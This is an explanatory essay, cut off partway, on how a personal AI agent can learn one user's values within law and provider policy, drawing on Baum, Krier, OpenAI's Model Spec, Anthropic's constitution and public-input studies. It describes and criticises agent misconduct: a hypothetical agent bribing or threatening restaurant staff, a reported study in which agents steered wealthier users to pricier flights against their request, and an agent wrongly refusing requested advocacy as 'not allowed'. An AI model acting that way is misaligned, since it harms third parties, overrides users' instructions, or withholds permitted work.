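# Personal and collective alignment: how an AI agent acting for one person can learn that person's values, as distinct from the rules of a jurisdiction

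## What it means to align an agent to a person or to a collective

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending an email or paying for a ticket, without a human directing each step. A personal agent does this on behalf of one person. What it should do depends on that person's own aims and values, and on rules that apply to many people, such as a country's laws and the standards of the company that supplies the agent. Personal alignment concerns how an agent can learn what its user values and act on it within those rules.

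In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) gives the example of Peter, who tells his assistant agent, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. On the way home, Peter finds two emails confirming the booking, one from Adam and one from the restaurant. He has what he asked for, but Adam may have got the table by bribing the staff or threatening the shift manager, so Peter can't tell from the emails whether Adam behaved as it should.

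### The basic terms

Peter is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests or information may differ from the principal's. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the term to AI in a broad sense, in which developers, regulators and people whom a system merely affects can count as principals. In the narrow sense, a personal agent has one principal, the person who delegates to it.

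*Alignment* is the fit between an agent's behaviour and some standard. Calling a system aligned makes little sense without saying with whom, because, as LaCroix points out, the same system can suit one principal and fail another. *Personal alignment* means making an agent act on the values of its one principal. *Collective alignment* means making an AI system follow standards that a group has set or endorsed. Adam shows personal alignment by picking a quiet corner because Peter and his wife like to talk over dinner, and collective alignment by refusing, whatever Peter thinks of bribes, to bribe the head waiter.

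A *value* is something a person considers important across many situations and uses to judge options. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes values similarly, as "fundamental beliefs that guide behaviors". A *preference* is narrower and ranks particular options. Peter's preference for this restaurant over the one next door may express a value, such as making his wife happy, or it may be a passing mood. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "fleeting wants" and durable values that a person would endorse on reflection. The difference matters when plans fail. If the restaurant has closed for repairs, Peter's preference for it no longer helps Adam, but Adam can look for a suitable alternative if he knows why Peter chose it.

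A *rule* binds the agent whether or not the principal likes it. Jurisdictional rules, such as a law against bribery, are legal requirements that apply because of where the agent, the principal or the transaction is located. Other rules belong to provider policy, the behaviour standards published by the company that supplies the agent. These might include a ban on its agents posing as humans over the phone.

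A *default* is what the agent does when nobody has instructed it otherwise, and the principal may change it. If Peter doesn't give a time, Adam might book for seven o'clock. Websites have defaults too. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tests agents that book and buy for simulated users, and in some scenarios the checkout page has an optional extra already ticked. The user's standing instructions forbid buying extras the user hasn't requested. An agent that leaves the box ticked breaks that instruction, because the extra stays in the order unless the agent removes it.

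### Aim, scope and constituency

Baum objects that researchers use "alignment" for several different things, and proposes distinguishing its aim, scope and constituency. The *aim* is the kind of standard, such as safety, ethics, legality or the user's intent. The *scope* is what is judged against the standard, either the outcome (Peter has a table) or the execution (how Adam got it). The *constituency* is the individual or collective that supplies the standard or judges success by it.

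Baum treats these as independent, and a variation on the restaurant case shows why. Suppose Adam did threaten the shift manager, and Peter approves when he hears about it.

| | Outcome: Peter has the table | Execution: Adam threatened the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Peter as judge | Aligned, since he wanted this table | Aligned, since he approves of the method |
| The collective as judge | Possibly misaligned, since others may prefer that somebody else had the table | Misaligned, since threats seriously violate shared moral standards |

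The collective's complaint about the outcome is weak. Every booking at a full restaurant disappoints somebody, and few people would want Adam to hold back for that reason. The complaint about the threat is much stronger, and Peter's approval does not answer it.

Baum uses a thought experiment to explain why the aims should be kept apart rather than replaced by one correct morality built into every agent. Philosophers discover the true moral theory, everybody accepts it, and engineers build it into all AI agents. The Jones family then sends its agent to do the weekly shopping, but the agent leaves to build wells and never returns. Under the theory, an agent without moral standing of its own ought to help those in greatest need before running errands for the comfortable. The agent therefore fails to do the family's shopping even though everyone agrees about ethics.

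The true theory may be less demanding than that, and Baum also doubts that morality requires people to be saints. But even a theory that lets the family have its groceries doesn't settle whether the agent should bring home carrots or crackers. The Joneses are the obvious people to decide that.

Baum also formally defines alignment as a matter of degree. Let X be a particular standard for an aim Y. If Y is legality, for example, X could be the law of the city where the restaurant stands. Let *p* be the proportion of the agent's behaviour that is consistent with X, over all the contexts where X is relevant. The agent's alignment with X is *f*(*p*), where *f* is a strictly increasing function. A perfectly aligned agent has *p* = 1. A sufficiently aligned agent behaves consistently with X often enough, in a wide enough range of foreseeable contexts, but Baum leaves open how much is enough.

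The same definition works with Peter's values in place of X, but with a drawback. Because *f* depends on *p* alone, a bribe and a booking for the wrong hour each count as one lapse. Most principals would not weigh them equally, and knowing which mistakes someone would mind is part of knowing their values.

The split between individual and collective is also fairly coarse. Varshney and colleagues sort alignment by its audience, which can be a single person with a personal assistant ("dyadic" alignment), a small group, a community or everyone. They observe that most of the literature deals with alignment for everyone, where a developer trains one set of general behaviours into a model for all its users. In the dyadic case, they expect the person and the system to adapt to each other.

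### Legal actions that the person would not want

Whether an action is legal and whether the person would want it are different questions, and an agent can get one right and the other wrong. Adam's threat is an example of an action that the person is content with but the law prohibits. Cases where an action is legal but the person would not want it are probably more common, and there is now experimental evidence of them.

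In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) built shopping agents on 13 language models and gave them access to the emails and profiles of invented users. The agents recommended flights, health insurance plans and graduate programmes from fixed catalogues of 200 items each. In one run, the user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. An agent with no information about the user returned a $91 economy ticket. An agent with access to the inbox found three emails about finance, inferred that the user would be willing to pay more, and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still on sale. Recommending business class is not ordinarily a crime, but it is plainly not what the user asked for.

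Eight of the 13 models systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users, even when requests were identical. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, whose flight recommendations cost $198 more on average for users in good financial shape than for users in financial trouble. On average, wealthier users got flights that cost $85 more than those recommended by an agent with no personal information, and poorer users got flights that cost $51 less.

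Priyanshu and colleagues concede that the price gap alone doesn't show that anybody is worse off. A rich traveller who says only "I have a meeting in Chicago" might well be glad of the better seat. The failure is clear when users ask for the cheapest option, and even then some of the agents steered them according to their wealth. Such an agent may have been right about the user's wealth, but it wrongly treated what the user could afford as what the user wanted to spend.

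*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers a personal assistant that handles financial tasks under agency law and fiduciary law, which govern people who act for others. Such an assistant would stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask the user for clarification where necessary. If those duties applied, the $601 ticket could be a legal failing too. A legislature that knows nothing about Peter can require an agent to follow his instructions and to ask when they are unclear, but the agent still has to learn from Peter how he would answer.

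### Krier's three layers

If both the collective and the person have a claim on the agent, someone has to specify how those claims fit together. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposed an arrangement in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a September 2025 essay written in a personal capacity. The essay is mainly about a future in which personal agents bargain with one another over nuisances such as noise and traffic. This works only if each agent knows its principal's preferences in detail, such as tolerating loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. The essay therefore has to address whom the agent ultimately serves.

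Krier's answer is a set of nested layers, like Russian dolls. The outermost is the law, which the state enforces and nobody can negotiate away. An agent may not help with fraud or hire a hitman, however well it knows its user. The next layer is the provider's terms of service, which may, for instance, keep the agent away from topics that the company considers harmful to its brand. Users can leave a provider whose terms they find too restrictive. The innermost layer is the individual user. Within the law and the terms the user has accepted, the agent should act as the user's advocate, and the user should have great freedom to tune it.

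One can read this as a procedure. Start with everything the agent could do, strike out what is illegal, then strike out what the provider prohibits. The actions left over form the *permitted set*, and the agent chooses among them by the principal's values. In Peter's case the bribe and the threat go at the first step. A great many tables, hours and prices survive both, and neither the law nor the provider has a view on which of them would make a good anniversary. (Whether the layers should always rank in this order is a matter of dispute.)

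Krier calls the innermost layer "the hardest part". It requires designing an agent that is mostly aligned to its user, producing evidence that it is, and continuing to evaluate it as it learns. This is hard because no text sets out Peter's values, and any he wrote would be incomplete and soon out of date. With laws and terms of service, an auditor can at least compare an agent's conduct with a written text.

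Krier doesn't think anybody needs a perfect solution, and expects competition to solve much of the problem because, with switching costs close to zero, users will quickly spot agents that serve them badly and move to better ones. The fare experiment gives some reason to doubt this. A user who receives a recommendation for a $601 ticket may never learn that there was one for $91, and people don't leave a provider over a failing they can't see. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, and LaCroix lists it among the ways an AI agent can fail its principal even when its objectives are right. Switching costs may also rise, because an agent that has spent a year learning somebody's habits is more useful to that person than a new one, even if the new one is more loyal.

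### Personal agents in use today

This has become a practical matter in the past few months, because large companies now offer such agents to the general public. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it reads a user's email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates, pays with the user's card and remembers preferences between sessions. It can also phone customer service (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer use it regularly; a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse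 Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

OpenAI's counterpart, Dots, arrived later in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2, OpenAI opened it to those paying $20 and extended it to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). It can also sign in to websites (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). It will soon have its own email address, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

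OpenAI and Meta both promise personal alignment, though neither calls it that. OpenAI writes in its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, that dots "learn what matters to you". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written of an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Both statements are advertising and are not evidence that the agents do this.

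The more concrete safeguard is approval. Constantin reports that Muse asks before doing anything consequential, and US subscribers approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. This should prevent many unwanted payments, but an approval request shows the principal what the agent has chosen, and not necessarily what it passed over. That hardly matters when nearly everybody would want the same thing, as in OpenAI's example of a Dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. It matters more in another of OpenAI's examples, a search for apartments that fit the user's budget and preferences. Suppose two apartments cost the same, but one is close to the user's office and the other is close to the user's elderly mother. Both are legal to rent, but an agent that shows the user only one of them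 has already judged what matters in that person's life.

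## Establishing which collective rules bind the agent

Before an agent weighs the apartment near the office against the one near the person's mother, it needs a list of the rules that apply. It has to exclude any lease that breaks local housing law or that the provider forbids its agents to sign.

The agent first lists the laws that bear on the task, then the provider's fixed rules, which no user can switch off, and then the provider's defaults. It marks each item as binding or as changeable by the principal. Binding items rule out some actions but seldom rank those that remain.

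Most of the difficulty lies in the marking. An agent that takes a default for a binding rule refuses things its principal is entitled to, and an agent that takes a binding rule for a default may land its principal in court. (Whether it should ever break a binding rule on the principal's behalf is a separate question.)

### Which law applies

Suppose Marta, who lives in Berlin, asks her agent to buy her a 1960s acoustic guitar. It finds one with a Brazilian rosewood back and sides for $6,000 in a Nashville shop. The company that supplies the agent is in California, and its servers are in Ireland.

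In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues list the places whose law might govern an AI system: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where anyone affected by its actions is located. It is unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these, but the agent has to work out an answer whenever it acts. Kolt and colleagues suggest that it could identify the jurisdiction from location data, information about the user and any contract that names a governing law, then look up the rules in a regularly updated database for that jurisdiction.

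Different jurisdictions govern different parts of Marta's purchase. Brazilian rosewood is a protected species, and selling it across a border generally requires permits, so the agent has to check both American export rules and European import rules. Germany taxes the import. The servers' location in Ireland may affect how the provider handles Marta's data, but it doesn't affect whether the guitar may enter Germany. An agent that applied only the law of Marta's home could miss the American paperwork, and customs officers could seize the guitar.

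The agent also needs to know which areas of law to search. Kolt and colleagues divide them into private law (such as agency, tort and property law) and public law (such as criminal, constitutional and international law). Several of these apply to Marta's guitar. Agency law affects whether the agent can commit her to a price, an international treaty protects the rosewood, and smuggling is a crime.

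All these laws are written for people and companies, and an AI agent is neither. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose designing agents to follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same job, whether or not those rules legally bind the agent. For example, a human buyer may not lie on a customs form, so the agent shouldn't either. This works less well for offences that depend on intent, because it isn't clear what it would mean for an agent to smuggle something knowingly.

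Even the right law can be hard to interpret. A consumer in the EU who buys online from a business can usually return the goods within 14 days. Whether Marta can use this right against a shop in Tennessee depends largely on whether the shop "directs" its business to Germany, and "directs" is vague. Kolt and colleagues treat the method of interpretation as something designers must choose. A textualist would ask what "directs" ordinarily means, and a purposivist would ask what the rule is for, which is roughly to protect consumers whom foreign traders seek out.

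Courts also build on earlier decisions, and one is relevant here. In a 2010 case about which country's courts could hear such disputes, the EU's Court of Justice held that a seller doesn't direct business to a country merely because people there can open its website. Judges should look for signs such as the use of another country's currency or an international dialling code. If the Nashville shop quotes only dollars and has never advertised abroad, Marta probably can't count on the 14 days. The agent should tell her so before she pays, because being unable to return the guitar could change her decision.

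How well agents do this is largely unknown. Kolt and colleagues point out that most evaluations measure whether a model can perform legal tasks, such as answering bar exam questions, and few measure whether an agent obeys the law while doing other work. They also call legal compliance a "lower bound", and providers usually require more.

### What the provider fixes and what it leaves open

Some provider rules extend existing law to places where it might not otherwise apply. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces a clause from OpenAI's terms of use for the "rest of the world", dated January 2026. The clause bars customers from using the services in, or for the benefit of, any country under a US embargo. A Brazilian customer who orders from such a country may break the terms without breaking Brazilian law. The agent should list the clause as provider policy and mark it as binding, but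 it shouldn't tell the customer that Brazilian law forbids the purchase.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's main statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current version, dated October 29, 2026, as reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (businesses that build products on its models) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

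The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by five levels of authority, which from the top are Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. An instruction at a higher level overrides a conflicting one at a lower level, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. The new version updates this chain of command, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

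Nobody outside OpenAI can change Root and System rules. Root rules hold everywhere, while OpenAI can vary System rules from one product or group of users to another. Instructions from developers and users rank below both, along with defaults that OpenAI has placed at each level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two strengths of default. A hint is enough to override a Guideline. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override User-level defaults, such as objectivity, because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

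A personal agent that has read a year of Marta's emails is allowed to adopt her tone without asking, but not to conclude from them that she would like it to be less truthful.

If Marta's agent followed the October 2025 levels, part of its list might look like this:

| Item | Source | Can Marta change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain permits for the rosewood | American and European law | No |
| Act only within an agreed scope | Model Spec, Root | No, but she sets the budget and deadline |
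| Comply with applicable laws | Model Spec, System | No |
| Give no definitive financial advice | Model Spec, Developer | No, but the app's developer can |
| Present matters objectively | Model Spec, User | Yes, by saying so |
| Don't swear | Model Spec, Guideline | Yes, even by implication |

The second row shows why a plain yes or no is sometimes too crude. OpenAI requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The user can't waive this collective rule, but she decides the terms, and the rule can't operate until she has done so. OpenAI also wants the agreement to settle the most important doubts about the user's "goals and values". In OpenAI's example, an assistant planning a business trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings, then waits for the user's corrections.

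Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, relies less on fixed levels. Anthropic writes that most of the text describes factors for Claude to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments", with a few hard constraints on what Claude should never do. Anthropic also uses "principal" in the broad sense, to cover itself, the operators who build on its models and the end users, and offers heuristics for weighing what each wants. Users can change some of Claude's habits, for instance by asking for blunter criticism, unless the operator has ruled that out.

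Anthropic may also issue more specific guidelines on topics such as medical advice. It wants Claude to put these ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with openness, including about the "general precedence" of its own interests over those of users and operators.

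OpenAI labels its rules, so an agent can often tell from the label whether the user may change one. Under Anthropic's constitution, the answer depends more often on the circumstances, so the agent has to judge what is binding as well as what is best. This should work better in cases nobody foresaw, but it makes it harder for Marta to predict what she is allowed to change.

### Adapting a model to a country

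Provider policy can also vary by country. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes how the company adapts its models to local languages, laws and culture. Few countries can build a frontier model, and governments have told OpenAI that they want more than a translation of an existing one. OpenAI's pilot was a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

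OpenAI sets some limits that it won't adapt for anyone. No deployment may enable severe harms such as mass surveillance or persecution, or be used to manipulate people or erode "participation in civic processes". For its own consumer products, OpenAI also promises that localization won't override the binding rules of the Model Spec or deny people safety-critical information. A local version may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented".

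Objectivity is a User-level default, so a user can set it aside with an explicit instruction, but a government that commissions a local version can't. For example, Marta may ask for a one-sided case for electric guitars, but the German government may not arrange for everyone in Germany to get one.

Local law is the exception. If it requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will say in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself, and will also flag anything the law requires it to add. A personal agent's principal can then tell a legal restriction from the agent's own choice. The promise covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require companies that build on its models to do the same, so their personal agents may disclose less.

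### Public input into the rules

A company's policy can apply to many people without being a collective standard. Two experiments were attempts to give the public a part in writing such a policy. Participants had a different task in each.

The earlier study, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), had members of the public propose the rules themselves. It recruited 1,002 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, leaving 275 statements.

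To choose among these, Huang and colleagues didn't simply count votes. They sorted participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, which produced two groups, and scored each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Each term is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees. Suppose group A makes up 80% of participants. A statement supported by 90% of group A and 40% of group B has 80% support overall but scores 0.36. A statement supported by 75% of each group has 75% support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.56. The cut-off was 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if both agree equally.

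The cut-off was chosen only to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the one Anthropic had written for Claude. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The publicly sourced model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused.

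The moderators dropped the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. That reason doesn't apply to a personal agent with an email account. OpenAI addressed the question in the October 2025 Model Spec with a Root rule that forbids models to enforce the law on their own initiative.

In August 2025, after running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. All of them could read English.

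These participants never saw the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Each prompt came with four answers. Three represented different realistic opinions on how to respond, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria for a good answer, and wrote criteria of their own. Separately, the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

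People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed often on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI doesn't define the measure behind the 80% figure, but it refers to "pairwise preferences" among the study's limitations. If the figure counts pairs of answers that a person and the model put in the same order, random ranking would score 50%. The figure also measures agreement with only one model's reading of the Spec. Developers had already trained that model on human preference data, which may partly explain its agreement with people. OpenAI acknowledges this, and adds that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so another model might rank the answers differently.

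OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want a model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

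OpenAI, not the participants, decided which proposals to adopt. Its internal reviewers weighed them against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way, and the company warned that amendments to higher-level rules were less likely to be adopted. It adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside on principle or because they were not feasible. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Model Spec of September 12, 2025 included several improvements based on this public input.

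OpenAI was more cautious on other topics, such as political persuasion and erotica, because participants had judged one conversation at a time without having to weigh wider risks. Their rankings couldn't account for what targeted persuasion might do across a platform with hundreds of millions of users, and those who ranked erotica didn't have to consider children's safety or emotional reliance. The October 2025 Spec still banned political messages tailored to a particular person or demographic group and still allowed erotica only in limited contexts.

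OpenAI had respectable reasons for treating the public's input as advice and making the decisions itself. It also didn't take the final wording back to participants. The American experiment gave people more say over the text, but the result applied only to an experimental model. An agent therefore has to follow the policy its provider adopted, even if a survey suggests that most people would have written it differently.

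### Two sorting errors

Marta thinks $6,000 is too much for the guitar and asks her agent to write to the shop arguing for a lower price. The agent drafts a balanced assessment that mentions the guitar's excellent condition and the rising market for rosewood. When she complains, it replies that it has to be objective.

The agent has mistaken a default for a law. Objectivity is a sensible default when Marta wants to know what the guitar is worth, but she has explicitly asked for advocacy, and nothing on the list forbids an honest argument for one side. The mistake is hard for her to catch because she hears "I'm not allowed to" whether the agent is following a law or a default. An agent that records the source of each item on the list can check who has the power to change it, and shouldn't refuse Marta's request because of an item she can change herself.

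Mistaking a country's norms for the principal's own values does harm that is harder to notice. Suppose the agent pays the full $6,000 because people in Germany rarely haggle in shops. This is a reasonable guess about what someone it barely knows would want. OpenAI tells its models to assume, unless they have better information, that a user's goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person, and Newsroom America reports that the current Spec has a new default on following relevant social norms.

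The agent errs when it writes "dislikes haggling" in Marta's value profile, the record it keeps of what is important to her. She hasn't told it this, and she may love haggling. National averages are poor evidence about one person, and OpenAI concedes that despite the broad agreement in its study, there were cases where "no single default will satisfy everyone".

The mistake would become apparent if Marta moved to Marrakesh, where shoppers expect to bargain. The agent would stop applying a norm it had filed under Germany, but it would keep following the entry in her profile, and she would pay the asking price for everything in the market.

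## Finding what the rules leave for the person's values to decide

When Marta wants a rug in Marrakesh, her agent can check its provider's policy and Moroccan law and rule out a few ways of getting one, such as paying with forged notes. It is still allowed to pay the asking price, haggle for a minute, haggle for an hour or walk away. The rules don't determine which of these is best, since some people would pay extra to avoid an hour of haggling that others would enjoy.

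Rules are *underspecified* when they fit many different actions and don't determine which one to take. OpenAI has said this is true of its own Model Spec. Underspecification is the main reason a personal agent has to learn about its principal's values.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Law and provider policy exclude some actions, and so define a permitted set.
2. The permitted set usually holds more than one option.
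3. The rules do not rank the options in it.
4. The agent must still choose.
5. So something else ranks them, either the person's values or a default.

The first premise requires rules that are clear enough to apply, and vague legal standards sometimes aren't. The second has exceptions, because if Marta owes a fixed tax by a fixed date and there is one form to file, her values make little difference. But shopping, travel, housing and saving rarely leave so little choice. In the fare experiment, for example, each agent had a catalogue of 200 flights.

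The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) describes an AI system's possible behaviour as a landscape. Failures such as manipulation are basins, and laws and compliance requirements are hills that push the system away from them. A wide zone of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe" lies between the hills and anything a person would call good, and the rules don't draw the system towards any particular part of it.

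Krier argues that legislators lack the knowledge to fill that zone with more rules, and quotes the urban planner Alain Bertaud's remark that planners "cannot possibly know the reasons households may have" for choosing where to live. Similarly, an airline can't tell a life-threatening peanut allergy from a mild one, so it makes one rule about nuts for the whole cabin.

The fourth premise still holds if the agent does nothing or hands the choice back to the person. Doing nothing also has results, since pension contributions that nobody invests sit in cash. An agent that hands the choice back must still decide which options to show, as with the two apartments.

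The "default" in the conclusion could be alphabetical order, whatever the underlying model tends to pick, or a provider's own idea of a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that building in the provider's idea risks paternalism. They want users to set the aims, including users who would rather have an agent that simply follows instructions.

A default is good enough when nearly everyone wants the same thing, so the argument doesn't show that using a person's own values is always better. Numbers make it easier to see how badly a default serves people who want something else.

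### Two savers and three pension funds

Two people in the same country ask their agents to invest their pensions. There are three funds, each scored out of 10 for expected return and for ethics. Fund C is the best investment, but it is not licensed in the savers' country.

Each saver cares about both qualities, in different proportions. If *w* is the weight a saver puts on return, the fund's total for that saver is

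total = *w* × return + (1 − *w*) × ethics

Saver 1 has weights of 0.8 for return and 0.2 for ethics, and Saver 2 has weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The last column shows a default an agent might use for someone it knows nothing about.

| Fund | Return | Ethics | Saver 1 (0.8, 0.2) | Saver 2 (0.4, 0.6) | Default (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
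| C (unlicensed) | 10 | 5 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

If C were legal, both savers would want it, and an agent could act for either of them without knowing which one it was serving. The law removes C for both, which leaves saver 1 wanting A, by 6.8 to 6.2, and saver 2 wanting B, by 6.6 to 4.4.

A beats B whenever *w* is above 5/7, or about 0.71, so the agent only has to find out whether the saver's *w* is above or below that figure.

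A law can also affect the choice without excluding any option. Suppose the government introduces a tax break that raises B's return score from 6 to 7. B's total for saver 1 rises to 7.0, which is higher than A's. Saver 1 cares about return as much as before, but switches to B because it now pays better. The third premise still holds, because the tax break changes a score and the saver still ranks the options by their own weights.

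The example simplifies by taking the ethics scores as given. Two people who both give ethics a weight of 0.6 may disagree about whether a fund that holds shares in an arms manufacturer deserves a 2 or a 7. A real agent would have to learn both what its principal counts as ethical and how much ethics matters to them.

### What a default costs

The default picks B. Saver 2 wanted B anyway and loses nothing. Saver 1 gets a fund worth 6.2 when one worth 6.8 was available, and the difference of 0.6 is saver 1's *regret*. In general, regret is the total of the best permitted option minus the total of the option the agent chose, both calculated with the person's own weights.

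The word "permitted" matters because the licensing law accounts for 2.2 of the 2.8 points by which saver 1 falls short of C. An agent that knew saver 1 perfectly could recover only the other 0.6.

This is a good default. Its weights are the average of the two savers' weights, and it limits the regret from a wrong choice. A default that picked A would give 2.2 points of regret to saver 2. In a population of only these two types, A would give lower average regret only if more than about 79% of people were like saver 1, assuming that a point of regret is equally bad for each saver. So a provider that has to choose one fund for everybody should probably choose B, even though B is the wrong choice for saver 1.

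### The border test

To avoid that regret, the agent needs to know which considerations are the person's own. Neither saver has ever held C, so an agent that learns from their records might write "avoids C" in both value profiles. That would be the same mistake as writing "dislikes haggling" in Marta's.

An agent can test whether a consideration is one of the person's values by asking whether it would still guide them if they moved to a country without the rule. Both savers would buy C as soon as they could, so avoiding it was never one of their values. Saver 2 would still care about ethics after the move, and ethics would still count for 0.6 of the decision, although C's high return would now outweigh it.

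Religious law is a harder case. Suppose two savers live in a country that bans interest on religious grounds, and neither has ever earned any. One would refuse interest anywhere, while the other would open a savings account on arriving in London. Their records at home are identical, but the test separates them by what they would do where interest is legal. The ban on interest belongs in the first saver's value profile, even though millions of people share it.

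The test can give the wrong answer if the move changes more than the state's law. An Orthodox Jewish farmer in Israel may leave the fields fallow every seventh year. In Canada the same farmer could plant every year with a clear conscience, because the religious duty applies to the land of Israel. That would not show that the fallow year meant nothing to the farmer. In such cases it is better to imagine the person at home with no state rule on the matter.

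Some people value obeying the law for its own sake. A saver like this might refuse to buy C at home, even if nobody could find out, but willingly buy it abroad. The saver's habit of obeying local rules therefore passes the border test, although the licensing rule itself fails it. This habit can also affect how the saver ranks permitted options. For example, the saver may prefer to avoid a tax scheme that is legal but close to being illegal.

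Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used experiments with 14,034 people, most of them recruited online, to measure how common this respect is. In the basic task, participants moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line and lost money every second until they reached it. There was a red traffic light on the way, and participants were told that the rule was to wait for green. Waiting cost them about half their money. Participants were anonymous, and crossing on red harmed nobody and carried no penalty, yet between 55% and 70% waited.

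Gächter and colleagues then asked smaller groups what they would do if different proportions of other people obeyed the rule, or disapproved of breaking it. About a fifth would obey whatever others did or thought, about a third would never obey, and roughly 30% would obey once enough others did. The rest showed no steady pattern. Moving abroad could change how that 30% behave even if the law stayed the same, because their new neighbours might be more or less obedient. An agent that records a person as "law-abiding" should therefore try to find out whether that depends on other people. The sums were small and the rule was pointless, so the experiment can't predict how many savers would turn down an illegal C.

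Vague legal standards also make it hard to tell what the law leaves to the person's values. In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, Nay contrasts rules with standards. A rule is precise and brittle, like an if-then statement in a program. A standard, such as a duty to act "reasonably", extends to situations nobody foresaw, and people learn what it means from how courts have applied it.

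Suppose the law requires a pension adviser to act reasonably. Part of this duty is the same for every client, since no adviser may put a whole pension into lottery tickets. Another part depends on the client, since accepting B's lower return is reasonable for saver 2 but hard to justify for saver 1. To apply that part, the agent needs to know the saver's own values. The border test still helps to separate the two parts, because the adviser's legal duty might end at the border, whereas saver 2 would still care about ethics on the other side. The ban on lottery tickets belongs on the agent's list of rules, and the concern for ethics belongs in the value profile.

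### Law as information about values

Nay's larger proposal looks like an objection to the third premise. Nay treats law as a record of what people value, so AI agents can learn from it as well as obey it. If the record is good enough, the agent might not need to ask saver 1 anything.

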